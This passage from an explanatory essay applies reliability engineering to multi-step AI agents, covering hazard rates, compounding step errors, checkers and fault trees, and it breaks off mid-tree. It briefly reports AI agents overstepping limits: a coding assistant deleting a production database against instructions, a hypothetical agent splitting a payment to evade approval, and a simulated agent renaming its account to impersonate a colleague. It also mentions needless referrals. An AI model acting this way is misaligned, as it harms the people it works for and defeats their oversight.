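# Reliability engineering for machine-learning systems that act over many steps

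## What reliability engineers measure and how it applies to a learned system

Reliability engineering is the discipline of defining, predicting and reducing failures over time. It developed around physical products such as pumps, aircraft and memory chips, though its vocabulary is older than most of them. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, marine and life insurers used the theory in the nineteenth century to set profitable premiums.

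Engineers now apply the same tools to learned systems. A learned system consists of a model trained on data and the software, tools and people around it, and its behaviour comes at least partly from the model. Examples include self-driving cars and AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a sequence of actions with tools such as a web browser or a payments system. Both make long runs of decisions, over which small error rates add up. Long-horizon dependability is the ability to get through a long run of decisions, or a long period of service, without a serious failure, meaning one that causes large or irreversible harm.

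NIST distinguishes quality, the share of units that meet their specification on the day they ship, from reliability, which concerns how many still meet it after a week, a month or a year of use. A benchmark score, the share of test tasks that a model completes, is closer to quality.

### Survival, hazard and mean time between failures

The reliability function, R(t), is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If 500 pumps reach their thirteenth month and 5 of them fail during its 720 hours, the hazard rate in that month is about 5/(500 × 720), or 14 failures per million hours. Pumps that failed earlier are not counted. Each quantity can be calculated from the other because R(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard rate added up from the start to time t.

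Time here can be any measure of exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. A failure count means little without exposure. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements in California (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) and Zoox reported 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times Waymo's.

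When the hazard is constant, the reliability function takes a simple form:

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average operating time from one failure to the next in a repairable system. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for time t without failure is exp(−t/MTBF). A system with an MTBF of 1,000 hours therefore has only a 37% chance of running 1,000 hours without failure. It has a 90% chance of lasting 105 hours and a 99% chance of lasting 10. A 99% chance of lasting 1,000 hours requires an MTBF of about 100,000 hours.

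The 37% figure depends on the hazard being constant as well as on the mean. A machine that always failed at exactly 1,000 hours would have the same MTBF but would be certain to reach 999 hours.

For things that nobody repairs, such as light bulbs, the corresponding average is the mean time to failure (MTTF). NIST uses "hazard rate" only for units that fail once and leave the population. For a repaired system, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures", the expected number of new failures per hour. Both ideas apply to an agent. A single attempt at a task is like the bulb, since it either finishes without a failure or does not. The service that runs thousands of attempts is a repaired system, because engineers restart and patch it as it runs. If its failures arrive at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour period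 has no failures 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

For systems that can be repaired, engineers also measure availability, the share of time the system works. It equals MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and the mean time to repair. Availability differs from reliability, though the two are easily confused. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%, and so does one that fails every 10 hours and restarts in 36 seconds. Frequent short outages may be tolerable on a web page, but they are less so for an agent halfway through a bank transfer.

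A failure rate per hour is a poor measure for equipment that sits idle until something else goes wrong. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment does not work when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The valve must cut the risk of rupture by a factor of 150, which allows one failure in 150 demands.

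A filter that checks an agent's payments has the same role as the valve. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 100 hours and the filter misses one in 150. A forbidden payment then goes through about once in 15,000 hours, if the filter's misses are independent of whatever caused the agent to attempt the payment. The estimate also assumes that the agent's attempts don't become more frequent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that failures in an ordinary control system can raise the demand rate on the safety system behind it.

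### Falling, flat and rising hazards

The Weibull distribution drops the assumption of a constant hazard at the price of one more number:

R(t) = exp(−(t/α)^β)

Here α is a time scale, the age by which 63% of units have failed, and β is the shape parameter. The hazard falls with age if β is below 1, stays flat if β equals 1 (which gives back the exponential formula), and rises if β is above 1. In NIST's worked example, a fuel pump has a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours, and about 30% of such pumps fail within their first 4,000 hours. Keeping the scale and changing the shape gives these shares of pumps still working:

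| Hours of use | Shape 0.5 (falling hazard) | Shape 1 (constant hazard) | Shape 1.5 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 16,000 | 24% | 14% | 6% |

The pumps with the highest survival rate at 1,000 hours have the lowest at 16,000. An engineer who saw 96% of the rising-hazard pumps survive a 1,000-hour test, and assumed a constant hazard, would predict that 49% of them reach 16,000 hours, but only 6% do. For the falling-hazard pumps, the same assumption predicts 0.3%, but 24% survive that long. Anyone who uses an agent's record on short tasks to predict its likely record on long ones faces the same problem.

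Many products show all three patterns in turn. The hazard starts high and drops over weeks or months as defective units fail, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and rises again as parts wear out. Plotted against age, the hazard forms the bathtub curve, which NIST reports for a wide range of mechanical and electronic equipment, including repaired systems.

Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from a statistics software company, lists program errors as an example of falling hazard because they are most common just after release. The hazard usually falls because people find and fix the errors, but it can also fall when nothing improves. If a group contains sturdy and fragile units, each with its own constant hazard, the hazard of the whole group declines because the fragile units fail first and drop out. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same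 curve.

### Why software that does not wear out still has a failure rate

A program's instructions do not wear out or corrode, and neither do a trained model's weights, the numbers that training sets. IEC therefore separates random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation, from systematic failures, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a faulty modification. Its overview cites a small HSE study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery, many of which happened without any part breaking. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of the incidents and changes after commissioning in another 20%. More than 60% of the failures were built in before the equipment entered service.

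A systematic fault does harm only when an input triggers it. Suppose a program mishandles one in 100,000 of its inputs and receives 50 inputs an hour. It will fail about once every 2,000 hours. Nothing in the program is random, so when it fails depends on which inputs arrive. If different users send different requests, the failure rate changes even though the program stays the same.

Language models add their own randomness because they usually draw each piece of text from a probability distribution. The same request can succeed once and fail the next time, so each input has a probability of failure rather than the fixed outcome it would have in an ordinary program. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same average accuracy as one that fails at random. If an agent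 with 90% accuracy always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, retrying them is useless, but its owner can send them to a person. If it fails one time in ten on every task, retrying may help a great deal, but nobody knows in advance which attempts will fail.

None of this guarantees a constant hazard. Inputs come in clusters, since one unusual customer may send forty similar requests in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues fitted a model to the California driving data in which each company's failure rate per mile follows a smooth trend. The model fit two of the four companies well, but monthly counts at the other two had two to three times the variance it allows. The hazard can also rise without any wear, when a supplier changes a software interface or when real-world conditions come to differ from the training data.

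### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. The operating conditions cover intended users, inputs, tools, expected drift, and any hostile behaviour the system must withstand. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it holds only while the conditions stay materially the same. When the model, prompts, tools or policies change, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects, which is demanding when developers update an agent every few weeks.

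Failure is hard to define, and NIST leaves the definition to the engineer and the customer. An agent that pays a company's suppliers can serve as an example. It matches invoices to purchase orders, pays sums up to £5,000 by itself, and must ask a manager about anything larger.

Suppose a system enters the wrong payment amount in a draft and corrects it before any money moves. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on certifying large aircraft, treats an error as a possible cause of failure, not as a failure itself. On that reasoning, the system made an error at one step but still did its job as a whole. If the wrong amount leaves the account and the company recovers it the next day, a failure has still occurred, though the recovery makes it less severe.

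Refusals are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the matter to a person. This is sensible for a garbled invoice, but without a limit, the rule would give a perfect record to an agent that referred every invoice to the manager. Like downtime, a needless referral does no harm in itself but leaves the service unavailable when someone wants it. Needless referrals belong in a separate count from failures, much as availability is separate from MTBF. If one leaves an invoice unpaid past its due date, though, that is an ordinary failure.

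Suppose the agent receives a genuine invoice for £9,000 and pays it in two parts of £4,500, so that the manager never sees it. The right supplier receives the right amount, but Pan and colleagues would still record a failure, because their definition includes unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as well as wrong results. The broader definition is justified because splitting the payment of a fraudulent invoice in the same way would cost the company £9,000, and a count of wrong payments would give no warning of that risk.

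They also treat a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. This part of the definition is difficult to apply. As they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be made up after the fact, so a count of unsound reasoning depends heavily on who judges it.

These choices can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices in a month, with 6 wrong payments, 3 split payments that evade approval, and 40 draft errors that it corrects in time. Counting only the wrong payments gives one failure per 1,667 invoices. Including the split payments gives one per 1,111, and also including the corrected drafts gives one per 204. Because the rate varies this much for the same behaviour, engineers define failure before they start counting.

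### How often and how bad

A failure rate also leaves out how severe each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A failure rate counts that deletion the same as a badly formatted date.

The usual remedy is to define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. Pan and colleagues use this product, as do Rabanser and colleagues, but it can give frequent minor violations the same score as rare severe ones. One violation in ten with a severity of 0.01 scores the same as one in a thousand with a severity of 1. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide rare disasters.

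Their severity scale is still rather flat. It gives a low-severity violation 0.25 and a high-severity one 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. The FAA's scale is far steeper. The agency accepts a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure someone. Its limit is ten thousand times stricter, 10⁻⁹, for a catastrophic one, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

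Safety equipment often makes an accident less frequent without making it less severe. In an IEC example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years, but the accident would still kill one person.

### Targets in safety-critical industries

One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all aircraft systems combined, and assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour by 100 gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

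At least one learned system also has a numerical target. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules for automated driving give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a vehicle to market, based on accident data for existing cars, trucks and buses. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show it leaves no unreasonable risk. The European target is closer to the FAA's 10⁻⁹ than it looks, because it covers the whole vehicle while the FAA's covers a single failure condition.

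For safety functions that act on demand, IEC sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function must cut risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function must cut it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

| Event | Target | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Major failure condition in a large aircraft | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | FAA |
| Hazardous failure condition (serious or fatal injury to a few people) | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | FAA |
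| Catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | FAA |
| Death involving an automated vehicle | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation (indicative) | European Union |
| SIL 4 safety function fails when needed | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | IEC |

An agent that failed once in 1,000 task-hours would have a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which the FAA accepts only for minor conditions such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. The table is useful mainly for comparing failure rates, because aviation's strictest figure would be an unreasonable requirement for most agents, whose work can't kill anyone.

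Regulators do not expect anyone to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by watching aircraft fly. HSE treats 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate that anyone may claim for a high-integrity system in continuous use. The FAA treats its numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and it separately requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. Because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, the FAA accepts development assurance for such systems, which consists of planned checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. Development assurance is harder for a neural network because nobody wrote its weights to meet a list of requirements.

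## How small error rates add up over many decisions

Developers can measure an agent's success rate on a single step far more easily than its success rate on a long task. The single-step rate is often high, at 99% or 99.9%. Using it to estimate the success rate for the whole task takes one line of algebra and some strong assumptions, and most of the disagreement about long tasks is over those assumptions.

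### The basic calculation

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Assume that p never changes, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a task of n steps with probability

P(success) = p^n

To find how long a task the agent can finish with a chosen probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

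n = ln(s)/ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and calls the result the horizon length. This is the constant-hazard case again, with time counted in steps instead of hours. The hazard per step is the error rate, 1 − p, and when that rate is small, p^n is almost equal to exp(−n(1 − p)).

| | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
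| Success over 10 steps | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Success over 100 steps | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| Success over 500 steps | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| Success over 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| Steps at 50% success (about) | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Steps at 90% success (about) | 10 | 105 | 1,054 |
| Steps at 99% success (about) | 1 | 10 | 100 |

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time therefore fails about two in five of its 500-step tasks.

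Steps usually differ in difficulty, so a high average accuracy can hide an unreliable step. If 499 steps never fail and the last fails half the time, the average step accuracy is still 99.9%, but the task succeeds only 50% of the time. For a given average, p^n is the best case, because the product is largest when all steps are equally reliable. A more cautious estimate applies the worst step's error rate to every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does this for a 12-step chain of reasoning about regulations. With a worst-case error of 3% per step, the chance of an error-free chain is at least 69%.

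### From one agent to a fleet

An operator who runs millions of tasks cares less about one flawless run than about the number of serious failures. Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its decisions and one error in 1,000 is serious. That is one serious failure per million decisions. One copy making 100 decisions a day would have a serious failure about every 27 years, and its owner might reasonably call it safe. A fleet of 100,000 copies, making 10 million decisions a day, would have about ten a day.

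To have only one serious failure a year, the operator would have to cut the failure rate by a factor of 3,650, to about one in 3.65 billion decisions.

The average is ten serious failures a day whether or not the failures are independent, because expected counts add up either way. Dependence changes how the failures are spread over time. If they are independent, nearly every day will have between 4 and 17. But if all the copies run the same model, a new invoice format that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in the rest. The fleet could then go weeks without a serious failure and have several hundred in one afternoon, with the same long-run average.

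The least certain number in the calculation is the share of errors that are serious. Developers usually measure error rates on routine decisions, which are plentiful, and apply them to rare, high-stakes ones. But an agent may do better on large payments because a manager has to approve them, or worse because it has seen few examples. Until someone counts the serious errors, the share of one in 1,000 is a guess, and the estimate of ten serious errors a day depends on it.

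### When errors come together

Within a single task, p^n usually underestimates the chance of success when errors are linked. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both succeed in 81% of runs. If they always fail in the same runs, both succeed in 90%.

Variation in error rates between tasks has a much larger effect over long tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with no errors at all, and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per step. The average error rate is 0.1%, so p^n with p = 0.999 predicts that 0.7% of 5,000-step tasks will succeed. In fact about 50% will, since all the easy tasks succeed and nearly all the others fail.

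*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than p^n. Its appendix gives an upper bound on the chance that every step succeeds, but the bound is wrong for the two linked steps above, where it gives 75% and the true chance is 90%. The appendix correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. However, if the mean stays the same, a larger variance usually means more runs with no errors, as well as more runs with many.

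*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding of errors as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs either going fine or failing badly. This is only partly good news for operators, because nobody can yet reliably predict which runs will fail.

### Detecting and repairing errors

People and programs detect and repair many errors before they cause harm. Coverage is the fraction of errors repaired in this way, and the rate of harmful errors is the original error rate multiplied by (1 − coverage). With p = 99.9% and 90% coverage, one step in 10,000 does harm, and the 500-step task succeeds 95% of the time instead of 61%. The fleet's ten serious failures a day fall to one if the checks catch serious errors as often as trivial ones.

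Checking can also do damage. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a checker by its catch rate c, the fix rate r for errors it catches, its false-alarm rate f on correct steps, and the rate b at which a needless correction breaks a correct step. The chance that a step ends up right is then

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Checking helps only if it repairs more steps than it breaks, or (1 − p)cr > pfb, where p is the agent's step accuracy, cr is the checker's coverage (the share of errors it repairs), f is its false-alarm rate on correct steps, and b is the share of false alarms that lead to a harmful correction. A more reliable agent makes fewer errors to repair, so its checker must raise fewer false alarms to be useful. Consider a checker with 90% coverage that raises a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, where one false alarm in ten leads to a harmful correction.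 For an agent with 95% step accuracy, it repairs 4.5% of steps and breaks about 0.1%, so it is well worth using. For an agent with 99.9% accuracy, it repairs 0.09% and breaks about 0.1%, so the agent would do slightly better without it.

Dastidar's measurements are well short of 90%. In a test of the company's AI business analyst on 400 spreadsheet tasks, the checker caught about 20% of failing tasks and the system fixed about 75% of those, for a coverage of 15%. No false alarm ruined a correct task. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the rates are per task, not per step. If the same rates held for each step, the success rate on the 500-step task would rise from 61% to only 65%.

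Agents sometimes notice their own mistakes without a separate checker. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of multi-turn tool use, with another model judging what counted as an error. It corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that runs that recovered from every error finished the task more often, while runs that recovered from only some did about as badly as runs that recovered from none.

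Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied why recovery fails by having a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases the agents did nothing about it. An agent or a checking tool noticed a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so it can't be used to estimate overall coverage. Still, the results suggest that the agents could have detected many of the missed errors from information they already had.

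Recovery can also come several steps after the error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, models a system as either on track or off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If the system has a 0.1% chance of leaving the track at each step and a 9% chance of returning, its probability of being on track levels off at about 99% rather than decaying towards zero as the task gets longer.

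When an agent can take irreversible actions, its chance of avoiding disaster again shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose that, at each step off track, the agent has a 9% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of doing something it cannot undo, such as deleting a customer's records. It then recovers from 90% of excursions, which is its coverage, and its chance of avoiding disaster shrinks at a tenth of the rate it would if every error were fatal.

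*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that the main problems on long tasks are irreversibility and agents' failure to notice their own mistakes, rather than the frequency of errors. Halving the error rate and halving the share of errors that go uncaught each double the length of task an agent can finish, so the paper's claim is better read as a practical one, that catching the first error is currently easier than reducing the error rate. Another option is to take a vote at every step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that this can hold the overall chance of failure to a chosen level with a number of model calls that grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, if the samples are independent and the right answer is always the most likely one.

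### When only a few steps matter

Many steps in a long task can go wrong without making the task fail. An agent that pays suppliers may use 480 of its 500 steps to open pages and reformat text, and only 20 to decide whom to pay and how much. If errors in the other steps are harmless, the relevant n is 20, and with a per-step success rate of p = 99.9%, the task succeeds 98% of the time.

Critical steps are hard to count because a step can cause a failure without changing anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. The renaming and the misdirected message were the only two of the run's 98 actions that changed anything outside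 the agent. Counting only those two would put n at 2 and miss the earlier decision that led to them, which was to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. Across the 95 failed runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. An agent that misreads a bank account number at step 30 may not pay the wrong person until step 400, so step 30 is critical too.

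*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software tasks that required calls to web services, first as single subtasks and then as chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Across the benchmark, the success rate on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the individual pass rates, so these chains failed only as often as shorter chains of independent subtasks would.

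This is good evidence against multiplying subtask scores, but weaker evidence that agents avoid compounding errors. Wan and colleagues designed few of the subtasks to depend on earlier ones, and successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically took only 14 calls. The formula p^n gives a 74% pass rate for about four subtasks at 93% each, so the agents may have had much less than 20 subtasks' worth of work to get right.

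Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply the idea of critical steps to language models, which write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

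e_key is the error rate on key tokens, and e_non is the much lower rate on other tokens. In the reviewed research, about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context.

If key tokens are always 9% of the text, the chance of a fully correct text still falls exponentially with length, because the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length. Concentrating the same number of errors in fewer places doesn't help either. A 1,000-token text with a 0.1% error rate on every token is fully correct 37% of the time. If the errors occur only on 90 key tokens, at a rate of 1.1% each, the text is still fully correct 37% of the time.

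The argument works if k grows more slowly than the text does. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no other errors, a text with 10 key tokens is correct 90% of the time. Make the text 100 times longer, and the result depends on the growth of k:

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in the longer text | Chance it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 37% |
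| Stops at 20 | 20 | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k may level off because even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for an essay with one thesis, but less so for a ledger in which every entry must be right. They call their model descriptive and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

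### When errors breed errors

An error can also make the next step harder. Researchers have analyzed this effect in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. A system trained to copy a careful driver sees thousands of examples of a car in the middle of its lane and almost none of a car halfway onto the verge. If a small mistake puts it there, it has almost no examples to follow.

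Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, every step after the first error is also wrong, so an error at the first step costs T mistakes, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. If the error rate is the same at each step, the expected number of mistakes is at most

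ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The general bound is T²ε, which also covers errors concentrated at the start. Either way, the total error grows with the square of the task length.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen showing that expected mistakes can grow quadratically with the number of steps. Each output in the example depends on the one before, so a mistake makes later outputs wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If each error affected only its own step, the expected totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

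The quadratic bound applies to the number of mistakes, not the chance of a flawless run. Until its first error, the learner meets only situations that the expert would have met, so it still has at least a 1 − Tε chance of making no errors. The formula p^n counts a run as failed at its first error, so later errors don't change the result. Errors that lead to more errors matter when each mistake does its own harm, or when an engineer is relying on the agent to recover.

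The remedy is to train the learner on its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The learner now has examples from the verge. If its error rate is ε in the situations it actually encounters, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most

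u × T × ε

where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With ε = 0.1%, T = 100 and u = 5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 under T²ε.

The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because the two error rates are measured on different situations. Driving on the verge is harder than driving in the lane, so a learner may well have a higher ε on its own situations than on the expert's. The linear bound also depends on u being small. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small when the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, but that it can be as large as T. If a single mistake sends the car off a cliff, even an expert cannot recover, and the bound is quadratic again. For serious failures, this kind of training helps mainly by making the first mistake rarer.

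Language models face a similar problem because they write each token after reading everything they have written so far, including their errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model in which each past error adds a little to the chance of the next. The error rate at step t is then about

q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the error rate at the first step and c the strength of the effect. With q = 0.1% and c = 1%, the error rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The formula is only a qualitative sketch, with no values fitted to data, though Sinha and colleagues did measure rising error rates in controlled tests, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last.

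### LeCun's argument that errors doom long outputs

The best-known use of p^n in AI is an argument against language models. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

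LeCun (2024) kept the slide in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. He also conceded in a 2024 interview that independence between errors is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses that interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

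If the error rate per token, e, were 1%, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, and a 2,000-token answer would be correct about once in 540 million attempts. Language models clearly do better, so either e is far smaller or the formula is incomplete.

The most common reply is that models correct their own errors. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter (the writer Gwern, according to Arbuzov and colleagues) points to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong result, then detect and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

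Another participant defends a version of LeCun's view, arguing that a model's text differs slightly from human text at every token, and that over a long passage these differences compound until the model is reading text unlike anything in its training data. A driving system trained by imitation has the same problem when it drifts onto the roadside. On this view, models should struggle most where people rarely publish their corrections, as in scientific papers, which present the finished argument without the false starts. Others reply that unfamiliar text need not be wrong, and that long documents tend to be modular, with each section depending on only part of what came before.

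The self-correction reply is right about language models but does not quite refute the formula, because of how LeCun defined e. His slide shows a tree of possible outputs with a smaller tree of correct ones inside it. If a model can still repair a slip and reach an acceptable answer, the slip has not left the smaller tree and does not count towards e. On that reading, the chance of a correct answer is exactly

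(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e_n)

where each e is the chance of leaving the tree at that token, given that the model has stayed inside so far. This holds without independence. It is just the chain rule of probability, and it does not doom anything.

The pessimism comes from the further claim that e stays above some fixed level. If e shrinks quickly enough as the text goes on, the chance that the whole answer is correct never approaches zero. For example, if e is 10% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of it at the third and so on, an answer of any length has at least an 84% chance of being correct. Whether e shrinks like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of writing.

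The chain rule of probability guarantees that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could represent any pattern of text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee concerns only what such a model can express, so it does not by itself answer the worry that errors snowball in the imperfect models people actually train.

Success rates also depend on what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures success as the probability that a whole output falls within a set tolerance of a reference answer. An essay can have a wide tolerance because a clumsy phrase doesn't ruin it. A proof's tolerance is close to zero because one false step invalidates it, but a program that checks proofs can reject the false step and let the model try again. Miranda therefore argues that the useful comparison is between language models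 with and without such a checker, and proposes testing whether a mathematical model that includes recovery fits success rates at different lengths better than (1 − e)^n does. An agent can't recover this way from an action it can't undo, such as sending money.

### What small gains are worth

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When errors are rare, ln(s)/ln(p) is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate about doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it increases the length of task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

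Steady growth in task length can therefore look like stagnation on tests of single steps. For the length at 50% success to double repeatedly, step accuracy has to rise as follows:

| Steps at 50% success | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 points |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |

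Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the task lengths measured by the evaluation group METR could double about every seven months while scores on short tests levelled off. The explanation relies on the assumptions behind p^n, including constant accuracy, which their own experiments contradict. It shows that shrinking gains in accuracy are compatible with exponential growth, but not that the growth will continue, because each doubling requires developers to halve the error rate again.

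*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* concludes that every model it tested must fall below any given success target on a long enough task, because none has perfect step accuracy. This is true when the chance of completing an n-step task is p^n, where p is the step accuracy, but it matters little in practice if the task would have to be longer than any that people want done.

The number of steps an agent can run reliably depends heavily on the required chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps without an error, but for a 99% chance the limit is 10 steps. To finish 693 steps with 99% probability, it could make an error on only about one step in 69,000.

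## Fault trees for systems that contain a learned component

An operator who can't get an agent down to one error in 69,000 steps can still put safeguards between its errors and serious harm. Fault-tree analysis is a way to calculate how often all the safeguards fail together. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, Jahanian (2025) dates it to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. US aviation and nuclear regulators now require fault trees, according to Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023) in *PFL*, which presents a formal language for querying them.

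### Building a tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and traces it back to its causes. In this example, an agent maintains databases for many customers, and the top event is that it irrecoverably destroys a customer's records. Agents have deleted real databases, but the probabilities used here are invented.

Four things have to go wrong in the same task. The agent sends a destructive command to the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy. A permission gate, a program that checks each command, lets it through. The employee who has to confirm deletions approves it, and nobody can restore the backup. These are the basic events, the causes that the analyst does not break down further.

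```
Customer records irrecoverably destroyed                  AND
├─ Agent sends destructive command to the wrong target    0.001
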